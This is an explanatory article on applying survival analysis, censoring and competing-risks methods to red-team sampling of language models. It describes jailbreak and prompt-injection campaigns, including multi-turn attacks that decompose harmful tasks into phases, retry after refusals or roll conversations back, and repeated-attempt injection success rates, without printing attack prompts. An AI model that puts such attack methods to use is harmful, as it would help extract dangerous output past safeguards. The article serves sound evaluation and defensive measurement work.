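# Estimating time to harmful output when red-team sampling is censored and risks compete

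## Red-team sampling as time-to-event data

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. To test a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, a tester sends it a prompt and collects the response. A judge, which can be a person or another model, then labels the response harmful or safe. The tester repeats this until the judge labels a response harmful or the sampling budget (the maximum number of responses allowed) runs out.

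The usual summary of such a campaign is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. The rate is easy to compute, but it leaves out the length of each attempt. A prompt counts as one success whether it yields harm on the second response or the nine-hundredth. If the tester stops before any harm appears, the prompt counts as one failure, whether it gave ten safe responses or ten thousand.

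Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, retains how long each observation lasted. Doctors use it to study the months between treatment and relapse, and engineers use it to study the hours a part runs before it breaks. Red teams usually measure time in draws, where a draw is one response sampled from the model and judged for harm.

### Why one prompt needs many draws

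A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely token early in the response can lead the model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

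Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful prompt. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models under 20 configurations, combining four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator), and had a judge label each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels in different configurations. Part of that variation comes from changing the temperature, which changes the token probabilities. With the temperature fixed at 1.0 and only the seed varying, about 13% to 24% of prompts still switched labels. Even at temperature zero, where the choice of token should not vary, 5% to 12% did. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to rounding differences in graphics processors and to the judge's own inconsistency.

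A single response is weak evidence about a prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled 100 responses to each prompt at each temperature and found that about 5.5% failed at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1.0. Safety benchmarks commonly take one to three responses per prompt, but a prompt that fails on 5.5% of responses will pass three in a row about 84% of the time.

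Testing easily finds failures that occur in several per cent of responses, but a well-trained model can have much rarer failures that may appear only at the scale of deployment. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation might cover thousands of queries, while a deployed model processes billions a day. If a harm has a one-in-a-million probability per response in both testing and use, a few thousand test draws will almost certainly miss it, but a billion responses will contain about a thousand instances.

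Engineers have the same trouble with good products. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the paradox that the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failure data needed to prove it. But test time without a failure is still informative. A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without breaking down probably does not have a failure rate of one per ten hours. Much of survival analysis is about how to use such unfinished observations properly.

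### The basic quantities

Number the draws from a prompt 1, 2, 3 and so on. The time to harmful output is

T = the smallest j for which draw j is harmful,

a quantity that Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, introduced as a safety measure under the name time-to-unsafe-sampling. If the first harmful response to a prompt is the 37th, then T = 37 draws; for a cancer patient the counterpart is the number of days from surgery to relapse. The clock can also count tokens or the turns of a conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), for instance, counts conversation rounds until a model under pressure first abandons a correct answer.

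The **survival function** is the probability that harm has not occurred by a given time:

S(n) = P(T > n).

If 940 of 1,000 prompts give only safe responses in 50 draws, the estimate of S(50) is 0.94. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, report a five-year survival of 0.29 for 825 women with ovarian cancer, meaning an estimated 29% were alive five years after diagnosis. Red teams tend to care more about the complement, 1 − S(n), which is the probability of finding harm by draw n. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, call it the discovery function.

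The **discrete hazard** is the probability that harm occurs at the next step, given that it has not occurred yet:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

If 200 conversations reach turn 6 without harm and 4 of them produce a harmful output at that turn, the estimated hazard at turn 6 is 4/200, or 0.02. An engineer does the same sum for fuel pumps, dividing the number that fail in their thirteenth month by the number still running when that month began. The two functions carry the same information, because surviving n steps means surviving each of them in turn:

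S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

With hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 at the first three turns, the probability of no harm in all three is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. The hazard is often more informative than the survival curve, which can only stay level or fall. In this example the hazard rises with each turn, a sign that long conversations carry more risk per turn than short ones.

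**Right censoring** means that observation stops before harm appears, so we know only a minimum for T. If a prompt's sampling budget runs out after 100 safe responses, T is greater than 100 draws, just as a machine still running at the end of a 1,000-hour test has a lifetime of more than 1,000 hours. The data for each run are a time and a flag that shows whether harm appeared or observation stopped at that time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used this format for agents, models that act over many steps. The event was an agent's first claim of a reward, and agents that reached step 20 without claiming one were censored at 20.

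Standard methods can handle any amount of censoring so long as it is uninformative. Clark and colleagues explain that people lost at a given point should be as likely to have the event later as people who stay. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) adds the usual qualification that this need only hold among cases with the same recorded characteristics. If the team fixes a budget of 100 draws for every prompt in advance, the censoring meets this condition because the budget cannot depend on the responses.

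**Informative censoring** occurs when that condition fails and the stopping time is related to the harm that would have followed, even after the analyst accounts for the recorded facts. If a tester abandons conversations that look unlikely to produce harm, the ones that continue are riskier than the ones that stopped, and an analysis that treats them as interchangeable will overstate the risk. Clinical trials can have the opposite bias. When patients withdraw because their condition is worsening, the trial doesn't record their bad outcomes, and the treatment looks better than it is.

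A **competing event** is an outcome that prevents the harm of interest from happening first, or at all, in that run. For example, a team timing the first leak of personal data might stop a run because the model has produced a violent threat instead. A refusal that ends the conversation is also a competing event, since no later turn can be harmful. In a study of cancer relapse, a fatal heart attack is a competing event. *Competing Risks* (2025) distinguishes such events from censoring because they make the event of interest impossible, whereas a patient who is censored after moving away may still relapse unobserved.

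Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 safety evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 79 merged budget exhaustion with failure, so an agent that ran out of steps was put in the same category as one that failed outright. Later analysis can't separate the two unless the original logs survive.

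### Where the methods came from

Survival analysis is about as old as statistics. *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis* (Aalen, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) dates it to the first life table, which John Graunt presented in 1662. A life table divides life into intervals, such as five years, and lists how many people survive each one. Nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used this kind of reliability theory to set their rates.

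In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier reduced the intervals actuaries had used to single moments. Their estimator multiplies the observed shares that survive each step, and a censored case counts in the denominators for as long as it remains under observation. Aalen and colleagues attribute the timing to the arrival of clinical trials, which followed fairly small groups of patients from day to day and recorded exact times, whereas actuaries had worked with large populations and coarse intervals. A red-team log is much more like the trial data, since it covers a few hundred prompts and records the exact draw at which each one failed.

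Engineers were working on the same problem in the 1950s. In *Some Theorems Relevant to Life Testing from an Exponential Distribution*, Epstein and Sobel used the first r failures among n items on test to estimate how long the items last, without waiting for the rest to fail. The theory also grew to cover several types of event. *Comment* (2008), a response to a lecture on the statistician Jerzy Neyman, credits Neyman and Evelyn Fix with laying the foundation for competing risks in 1951. In 1978 Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published a version of the Kaplan–Meier estimator that handles several event types.

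Survival analysis has only recently been applied to language models. The applications already mentioned, from conversation rounds to agent steps, date from 2025 and 2026, and Bouke noted in October 2026 that survival analysis of agent runs had so far covered only a single type of event. A red team tracking several harms has to borrow methods from medicine and engineering, where they have been used for decades.

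### Independent draws with one fixed probability

The simplest model supposes that each draw is harmful with the same probability p, regardless of earlier draws. Broadwater adopts this assumption for repeated draws of one prompt, which is reasonable when every draw starts from a fresh copy of the prompt. It is much less reasonable within a conversation, where each turn builds on the last. There the hazard can change from turn to turn, so S(n) has to be calculated by multiplying together one minus the hazard at each turn.

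Under the simple model, the first harm arrives on draw n when n − 1 safe draws come first and a harmful one follows:

P(T = n) = (1 − p)^(n−1) × p.

This is the geometric distribution, the counterpart for counted draws of the exponential lifetimes in Epstein and Sobel's work. For T to exceed n, all of the first n draws must be safe, so

P(T > n) = (1 − p)^n,

and the hazard equals p at every draw. The mean follows from a small trick. Draw number n + 1 takes place only if the first n were safe, so the expected number of draws is the sum of P(T > n) over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. That sum is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which equals 1/p.

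If each draw has probability p = 0.0001 of being harmful, the mean time to harm is 10,000 draws, and a run of 100 draws produces no harmful response with probability 0.9999^100, or about 0.99. A team that makes 1,000 such runs should expect about 10 to end in harm and about 990 to be censored.

The true mean of T is 10,000 draws, but two shortcuts give estimates that are far too low. Averaging T over only the ten or so runs that produced harm gives about 50, because within those runs the harm is almost equally likely to fall on any of the 100 draws. Averaging over all runs, with the time to harm in each censored run set to exactly 100, gives about 99.5. Both estimates depend almost entirely on the budget and would barely change if the model were ten times safer.

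The mean needs careful interpretation because the distribution has a long tail. Half of all runs would show harm by about draw 6,900, but about 37% would still have shown none after 10,000 draws. The model is also memoryless, so after 100 safe draws, the probability of harm on the next one is still p. Safe draws can reassure a tester who does not know p, because they make high values of p less plausible, but they do not change p.

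Real campaigns depart from this model in three ways that need correction. Prompts differ in p, so one pooled rate may describe few of them. Several types of event can end a run, so the probability of one type by draw n also depends on how quickly the others occur. Finally, some runs stop for reasons linked to the risk, as when a model closes a conversation just as the requests become more dangerous, and the remaining runs no longer resemble the full set that started.

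## Choosing the event, the clock and the quantity to report

When a red team reports no harm in 100 attempts, an attempt may be a fresh draw, one turn of a long conversation or a whole attack plan of ten turns. A hundred failed plans are much stronger evidence than a hundred safe draws, and a reader who doesn't know which was counted can't correct for the difference. The team also has to decide what counts as harm, how to treat runs that end for some other reason, and which probability to estimate. It should decide all this before sampling starts, because these choices determine what it has to log.

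### The event

Defining T as the first harmful draw still leaves open what the judge should count as harmful. Talokar and colleagues built STING, an automated red-teaming system for agents. Its attacker model follows a plan that divides a harmful task into phases, and the event occurs only when the target agent has completed every phase. An agent that completes three of four phases produces no event, even if it did something harmful along the way.

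The same runs can look different under another definition. Talokar and colleagues also graded them with checks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order. The two measures agree closely overall, but when the prompts named the tools to use, the graded score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 31.4 to 36.7 while its attack success rate fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. The margins of error are wide, about ten points either way on the success rates, so some of this may be noise. The measures also differ partly because some agents met the aim of a phase from their own knowledge without calling any tool, which counts as a successful attack but adds little to the graded score.

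The choice of judge also affects which responses count as harmful. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scored the outputs of multi-turn attacks with several judges, some giving a yes or no and one a grade on a five-point scale. Measured success changed substantially with the judge, because the judges had different thresholds for separating partial progress from success. A usable definition therefore includes both the judge and the threshold, for example "the first response that this judge grades 5 out of 5".

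Sometimes the event is something other than a harm, such as a model abandoning a correct answer in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. The researchers put 700 questions from 39 academic subjects to nine models and followed each correct answer with up to eight prompts pressing the model to change it. They censored conversations in which the model's answer was still correct after turn 8, and the data cover 36,951 turns. This set-up works well for red-teaming, but the paper's estimates should not be reused there, since a model that abandons a correct answer about economics may still never produce anything dangerous.

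That study also kept only the conversations that began with a correct answer. Survival analysts call this truncation, meaning that some cases never enter the data because of when, or whether, their event occurred. It makes sense for studying how models abandon correct answers, but each model is then tested on a different set of questions, those it first answered correctly. If a red team dropped every prompt that produced harm at the first turn so that it could study how safety erodes later, it would discard its worst cases, and its survival curve would describe only the remaining prompts.

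### The clock

Fresh draws are suitable for estimating how often a deployed model will respond harmfully to prompts like those in the test. The draws are independent, so their order carries no information.

Measuring time in turns suits long conversations, in which an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look innocent. It also lets the analyst relate the hazard to what has just happened in the conversation. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, an abrupt change of meaning from one prompt to the next sharply raised the hazard, while a large total of such changes was associated with a lower hazard. The paper suggests that models adapt. Selection could produce the same pattern, because a conversation that has already survived several abrupt changes was probably less likely to fail from the start.

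The number of turns in a transcript can understate how many times an attack queried the model. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues compared, a controller can retry a turn after a refusal, or roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue. An attack with eight turns and three tries at each can query the model 24 times, but the final transcript shows only eight turns. Zhang and colleagues therefore set separate limits on turns, retries, queries to the target and sampled strategies. When five published attacks had to work within the same limits, some lost much of their advantage.

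Tokens are a better unit when response lengths differ greatly or when a filter can stop a response partway. If one model writes 200 tokens per response and another 2,000, the same number of draws gives the second model ten times as much text in which harm could appear. But judges usually label whole responses. Unless someone marks where the harmful passage begins, we know only that it begins somewhere in the response.

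A defender may care most about queries to the target model. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that each extra query gives a monitoring system another opportunity to detect the attack. They reduce the score of a successful attack from 1 to

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of queries after the first and N is the maximum allowed. They applied it to PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt over 20 rounds, and the score fell from 17% to 13.6% on one model, from 31% to 24.8% on another and from 60% to 48% on a third. Each of these is exactly four-fifths of the plain rate. PAIR ran for all 20 rounds in these experiments, so every success took the full penalty regardless of the round that produced it. A measure of speed needs the time of the first harmful response, and the length of the run is no substitute.

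STING measures time in strategies, meaning complete attack plans. Talokar and colleagues took 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 prompt instances. They tried up to ten strategies on each instance, with up to ten turns per strategy. They stopped testing an instance at the first success, and right-censored it at 10 if all ten strategies failed. One step on this clock can therefore cover anywhere from one to ten turns. The target models ran at temperature zero where possible, so most of the variation came from the attacker's changing plans.

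Time measured this way depends on the attacker as well as the target. With a budget of five strategies, STING achieved an AgentHarm score of 28.0 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. X-Teaming, an attack designed for chatbots, scored 2.2 against the same model with the same tools and budget. "No success in five strategies" therefore means little unless the report also names the attack method that produced the strategies.

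### Restricted mean jailbreak discovery

To keep the timing that a success rate leaves out, Talokar and colleagues summarise the whole discovery curve in one number, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery, or RMJD. If D(s) is the probability of a success by strategy s and S is the budget, then

RMJD(S) = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S).

Suppose a red team tries up to four strategies on each of ten prompts. Against model A, the share of prompts with a success is 0.4 after the first strategy, then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Against model B, it is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Both models end at 0.6, but the RMJD is 2.0 for A and 1.3 for B.

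For each prompt, a success on the first of four strategies contributes 4 to the sum, a success on the fourth contributes 1, and no success contributes 0. RMJD is the average of these contributions. It gives early successes far more weight than Menon and Cheng's score does, where the slowest success still scores 0.8.

The maximum RMJD equals the budget S, so values are comparable only when S is the same. Two models can also have the same RMJD but different final rates. For example, a model that fails on half the prompts at the first strategy and on none afterwards has an RMJD of 2.0, the same as model A, though it withstood the attack on more prompts. RMJD is therefore best reported with the curve, or at least the curve's last value.

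### How a run can end

How to count a refusal depends on the clock. When the clock counts fresh draws from one prompt, a refusal is a trial that produced no harm, and it does not affect the next draw. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 such draws and gets 950 refusals, 45 harmless answers and 5 harmful ones. The harm rate per draw is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Leaving out the refusals gives 5 in 50, or 10%, which is the harm rate among answered draws and 20 times the rate per draw.

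Suppose the tester holds 100 conversations of up to ten turns. At turn 3 the model refuses in 60 of them and the conversation closes. Of the other 40, 10 later produce harm and 30 reach the turn limit. If the tester wants to know how often a conversation with this system ends in harm, the refusals are competing events and the answer is 10%. To estimate how often harm would have occurred without the closures, the tester instead treats the 60 conversations as censored at turn 3, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator gives 10 out of 40, or 25%. That estimate is right only if the censoring is uninformative, but the closed conversations may well have been more dangerous than the others.

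The same reasoning applies to the other ways a run can end.

| How the run ends | How to treat it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Budget exhausted | Right censoring at the last judged step | Whether the tester changed the budget after seeing responses |
| Refusal on a fresh draw | A trial without harm; sampling continues | Whether the tester gave up on prompts after several refusals |
| Conversation-ending refusal | Competing event for risk with refusals in place; censoring for net risk | Whether refusals come just as requests become more dangerous, which makes the censoring informative |
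| Another type of harm | Competing event if the run stops there or the question is which harm comes first; otherwise record it and continue | Whether the first harm changed the rest of the conversation |
| Account ban | Competing event if real users would face the same ban; otherwise censoring | Whether flagged content triggered it, and how many runs it ended at once |
| Technical error | Censoring at the last judged step, or a repeat of the draw | Whether errors are more common on long responses |
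| Cut-off output | Unknown label for that step, unless the visible part is already harmful | Whether harm could lie in the missing part |

The tester often decides whether a refusal ends a conversation. In STING, the attacker responds to a refusal by trying again with an altered message, so the refusal uses up a turn without ending the run. A simpler test script might stop at the first refusal, and the same model would then produce many competing events in that script's log and none in STING's.

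Some products can also switch models partway through. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, says that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some sensitive topics instead, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the team is testing the product, a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 counts as harm. If it is testing Fable 5 alone, the switch is a competing event or censoring, as a refusal would be.

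### Stating the question in advance

Clinical trials have a formal way to state such choices. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the American edition of a guideline by ICH, an international body that aligns rules for testing medicines across countries. Under the guideline, researchers should define an estimand, a precise description of what the trial is to estimate, before they choose a method. Drury et al. (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, note that causal inference has long used the term for a similar but only partly overlapping idea.

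The guideline focuses mainly on intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect either what later measurements mean or whether they exist. In a cancer trial, a patient's switch to another drug is an intercurrent event, and researchers must say how their question accounts for it. If a patient is still well when the trial closes, that is ordinary censoring instead, a missing-data problem to be handled in the analysis. In red-teaming, a refusal that ends the conversation is like the switch of drugs, and running out of budget is like the trial closing.

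The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to a refusal that closes the conversation, they lead to five different questions.

Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers use the outcome whether or not the intercurrent event occurred. A red team would open a new conversation after each refusal and keep counting turns until it saw a harmful output or exhausted its budget. This matches an attacker who starts again after a refusal. The strategy cannot work for an event that makes further observation impossible, such as a patient's death or a ban the tester cannot get around.

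A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the event, which for red teams means net risk. FDA warns that the imagined scenario needs to be specified precisely. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. "If the model had not refused" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the model complied with the request or that it declined but left the conversation open.

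A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A trial might count stopping a drug because of side effects as a treatment failure, and a product team might count either harm or a closed conversation as a bad result for the user. Benchmark firms faced a similar choice with Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a substitute model answered about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests, and the firm included those answers in its scores, much as under a treatment-policy strategy. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither scoring method is wrong, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge the model.

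While-on-treatment strategies consider only what happens before the intercurrent event. In red-teaming, that means counting only harm that occurs while the conversation is still open. FDA recommends also reporting when the intercurrent events occur. This matters because a model that closes every conversation at turn 1 has almost no time to cause harm, and readers could not tell from a low harm figure alone that this was why it was low.

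The last strategy restricts the question to a principal stratum, a group defined by how its members would respond to treatment. A team comparing two versions of a model might ask about the prompts on which neither version would close the conversation. This group differs from the conversations that happened to stay open on each version, which may involve quite different prompts. This strategy is the hardest of the five to use because nobody directly observes which prompts belong to the stratum.

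An estimand specifies the treatment, the population, the variable and the summary measure, as well as how these events are handled. For a red team, the treatment is the whole system under test, including its filters and instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair notes which of the two each evaluation used. It also reports that the safety instructions on the claude.ai website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A failure rate reported without the system's configuration is therefore incomplete.

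A full statement for one campaign might read, "We estimate the probability that a conversation of at most ten turns produces a response graded 5 before a refusal ends it, for prompts drawn from this set, with this attacker and the deployed filters on." The wording is clumsy, but two analysts using it would count the same events.

### Five quantities and the decisions they serve

The per-draw rate is the share of all draws that are harmful. If the test prompts resemble real ones, multiplying this rate by the expected traffic gives a forecast of the number of harmful responses. The rate is useful for decisions about overall exposure, such as how many incidents a response team should plan for.

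The attack success rate at N is the share of prompts that yield at least one harmful output within N draws. It suits decisions about a persistent attacker who needs only one success, with N set to the number of tries the attacker could realistically make. It can't be calculated from the per-draw rate alone. If each of 100 prompts has a 1% chance of yielding harm on every draw, about 63% of them will yield harm within 100 draws. If instead one prompt yields harm on every draw and the other 99 never do, the per-draw rate is still 1%, but so is the success rate at 100 draws.

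The cause-specific hazard is the probability of one type of harm at the next step among runs that have had no event of any type. In the earlier example of 100 conversations, if 2 of the 40 still open at turn 4 produce harm at that turn, the hazard there is 0.05. Engineers can use this hazard to find the point in a conversation where a monitor would do the most good.

Cumulative incidence is the probability that a given type of harm has happened by a given time, with refusals and other competing events left in place. It suits a decision about releasing the system as it stands. It can change even when the hazard of harm does not. In the example it was 10%, but it would fall to 2.5% if a new version closed 90 of the 100 conversations at turn 3 and the remaining 10 were as risky as before. With several kinds of harm and some censoring, estimating it takes more than simple division.

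Net risk is the probability of harm by a given time if the competing events were removed. It matters when a developer is considering dropping a feature that closes conversations, or when users will be able to disable it. We can't observe what the closed conversations would have led to, so any estimate of net risk depends on an assumption about them.

### Repeated attempts in published system cards

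Some system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now give success rates over repeated attempts. Most of these rates are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. VentureBeat reported that the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down results by type of software environment, number of attempts and whether safeguards were used. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

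This is far more informative than a single rate. We can also check the two figures without safeguards against the simplest model, in which every attempt has the same independent 17.8% chance of success. Under that model, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% after eight attempts and be practically 100% long before 200. In the test, more than a fifth of the cases still had no success by the end. Either some cases are much harder than others, or later attempts add little to earlier ones. The two percentages are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but the full curve and the results for each case could help.

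The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5%. In a separate browser test of Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection evaluation it includes.

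A rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts is clearly an improvement on 5.5%, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with more attempts. If every scenario carried the same risk on each attempt, about 0.13%, attacks would succeed in roughly 74% of scenarios within 1,000 attempts. If attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would stay at 2%. The rate also doesn't show whether the attacker learned from each failed attempt, or whether attempts blocked by a safeguard were counted as failed attacks or excluded from the total. For the browser result, readers would also want to know how many attempts each scenario faced.

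### What the log must hold

FDA asks researchers to record when intercurrent events occur and what kind they are, because nobody can reconstruct this later. Red teams have an easier job than hospitals, since software can write every line of the record. One row per response is the safest format, as an analyst can always add rows up but cannot split a total. The analyses of censoring, competing events and labelling errors need the following fields:

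- identifiers for the prompt, the run and the conversation, and for the underlying behaviour, since four wordings of one request are not four independent cases
- the exact system under test: model version, system prompt, safeguards, temperature and random seed
- the attacker's version, and whether it could see earlier responses
- the position of the response on every clock (draw, turn, retry, strategy, query and tokens), including turns that a rollback later erased
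- the full text of the response, and whether it was complete or a token limit or filter stopped it
- the judge's version, its raw score, the type of harm, and any second label from a person
- whether the response was a refusal, and whether the conversation could have continued after it
- which model gave the response, if a safeguard can switch to another
- the reason the run ended, from a fixed list like the one in the table, and whether the tester, the model, the provider or a fault ended it
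- the sampling budget and the stopping rule, with the date on which the team set them
- any score or note that the tester saw before deciding to stop or go on, because a correction for informative censoring can use only what someone recorded
- the account and the time of each query, so that runs ended by the same ban or outage can be grouped
- every prompt that the team excluded, with the reason

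## Estimating a rate when the budget simply runs out

A campaign is easiest to analyse when the team fixes the same budget for every prompt, stops testing a prompt at its first harmful output and loses no runs. Suppose also that every draw from every prompt has the same probability p of being harmful. Real prompts rarely share one value of p, but the methods for messier data all build on this case.

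### Harmful outputs divided by total draws

The maximum-likelihood estimate of p is the value that makes the observed data most probable. Under the geometric model, a run that ends in harm on draw t contributes (1 − p)^(t−1) × p, and a censored run of n draws contributes (1 − p)^n. If the runs contain N draws in total and r of those are harmful, multiplying all these terms together gives

L(p) = p^r × (1 − p)^(N−r).

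The logarithm of L is r ln(p) + (N − r) ln(1 − p). It peaks where r/p = (N − r)/(1 − p), which gives

estimated p = r/N.

A censored run adds its draws to N but adds nothing to r. NIST's handbook uses the reciprocal of this estimator, dividing total running time by the number of failures to get the mean time between failures. This estimate is the maximum-likelihood one even if some machines were still running when the test ended.

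In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with p = 0.0001 and a budget of 100 draws, the team should expect about 10 harmful outputs in about 99,500 draws. The pooled rate is then 0.0001, which matches p, and the implied mean time to harm is about 10,000 draws. Both earlier shortcuts gave estimates far from this value.

In a large campaign, stopping at the first harm doesn't bias the estimated rate upwards, even though every run that finds harm ends on a harmful draw. The decision to take another draw depends only on the draws before it, so each draw taken is still harmful with probability p. A run with a budget of n produces harm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and its average length is that probability divided by p. As the number of runs grows, r/N therefore approaches p, which means the estimator is consistent. With p = 0.01 and a budget of 100, for example, 1,000 runs produce about 634 harmful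 outputs in about 63,400 draws.

The bias can matter in a small campaign. If a team keeps sampling until it has seen 10 harmful outputs, r/N overestimates the rate by about 11% on average when harm is rare. Under that stopping rule, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is unbiased.

### Why averaging 1/T goes wrong

Averaging the prompts' individual rates can give a much higher figure than pooling their draws. If a prompt first yields harm on draw T, its individual rate is 1/T. Suppose three prompts first yield harm on draws 2, 50 and 148. The pooled rate is 3 in 200, or 1.5%. The individual rates are 50%, 2% and 0.7%, which average about 17.6%.

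With no cap on the number of draws, the expected value of 1/T is

p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = −p ln(p)/(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 this is 0.047, more than four and a half times the true rate. For p = 0.0001 it is more than nine times the true rate, so the relative error grows as models become safer. Testing more prompts doesn't help, because the average converges to the wrong value.

The average of the per-prompt rates is too high because of the prompts that fail early. A share p of prompts yield harm on the first draw, and each contributes a rate of 1. These prompts alone bring the average to p, the true rate, so anything the other prompts contribute is excess. Capping the number of draws makes little difference. With p = 0.01, a budget of 100 draws per prompt and a rate of zero for every censored prompt, the expected average is still about 0.044. The pooled rate avoids this problem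 because it weights each prompt by the number of draws it took.

### How precise the rate is

The standard exact interval for a fixed number of independent draws is the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. For 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate at which the team would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at most as many harmful outputs as it did. The lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at least that many.

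Nazeri and colleagues tested one prompt on one model at two temperatures. At 0.7 they found no harmful responses, so the interval's lower limit stayed at zero however many responses they drew. At 1.0 they found four, and the limits jumped when harmful responses appeared. A team that watches the interval and stops when it likes the result is therefore selecting the estimate it reports.

If each prompt stops at its first harm, the total number of draws is itself random, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is no longer exact. Engineers use a formula based on the chi-square distribution, which for a rate gives

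lower limit = χ²(α/2; 2r) / 2N,

upper limit = χ²(1 − α/2; 2r + 2) / 2N,

where χ²(q; k) is the value below which a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom falls with probability q, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. According to NIST, these limits are exact when a test runs for a fixed time and engineers replace each failed unit with a new one. They are approximate if failed units simply drop out. For counted draws they are always an approximation, but a good one when harm is rare. Ten harmful outputs in 99,500 draws give an interval from about 0.005% to 0.018%, so the upper limit is almost four times the lower one.

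That is a wide interval for nearly 100,000 draws. Precision depends mostly on the number of failures, and NIST notes that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. With r harmful outputs, the relative standard error of the rate is roughly 1/√r, or about 32% when r is 10 and 10% when r is 100. To halve the error, a team needs four times as many harmful outputs.

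### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The pooled rate assumes that the hazard is the same at every draw. The Kaplan–Meier estimator makes no such assumption. Let m(t) be the number of prompts still under test at draw t, and d(t) the number that yield their first harm at that draw. The estimated probability of getting past draw n without harm is

S(n) = [1 − d(1)/m(1)] × [1 − d(2)/m(2)] × … × [1 − d(n)/m(n)].

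Draws with no harm contribute a factor of 1, so a table needs only the draws at which harm occurred. Suppose a team tests 100 prompts, half with a budget of 10 draws and half with a budget of 20. Five prompts in each half yield harm within the first 10 draws, and five more in the 20-draw half yield harm at draw 15.

| Draw | Prompts under test | First harms | Share surviving this draw | Kaplan–Meier S |
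|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 5 | 95/100 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 95 | 5 | 90/95 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 45 | 5 | 40/45 | 0.80 |

At draw 10, all 100 prompts have either yielded harm or used at least 10 draws. The estimate of 0.90 equals the share of prompts without harm, 90 out of 100. The two are equal whenever every prompt has the same budget and no runs are lost. The prompts that survive one draw are then the ones tested at the next, so each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the number of survivors at the end divided by the number of prompts at the start.

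After draw 10, the two calculations give different results. Fifteen of the 100 prompts yielded harm, which suggests a risk of 15% within 20 draws, but sampling stopped at draw 10 for 45 prompts that might have yielded harm later. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 20%, which matches the rate among the 50 prompts sampled for longer, 10 of which yielded harm.

Lost runs have the same effect as short budgets. In NIST's worked example, engineers test 20 units for 200 hours. Six fail, and the engineers remove four working units early for other experiments. Counting those four as survivors gives a survival estimate of 14/20, or 0.70, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate is about 0.67. The gap is small because only a few units left early. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes little about the hazard, so it generally needs a considerable amount of data, as NIST warns.

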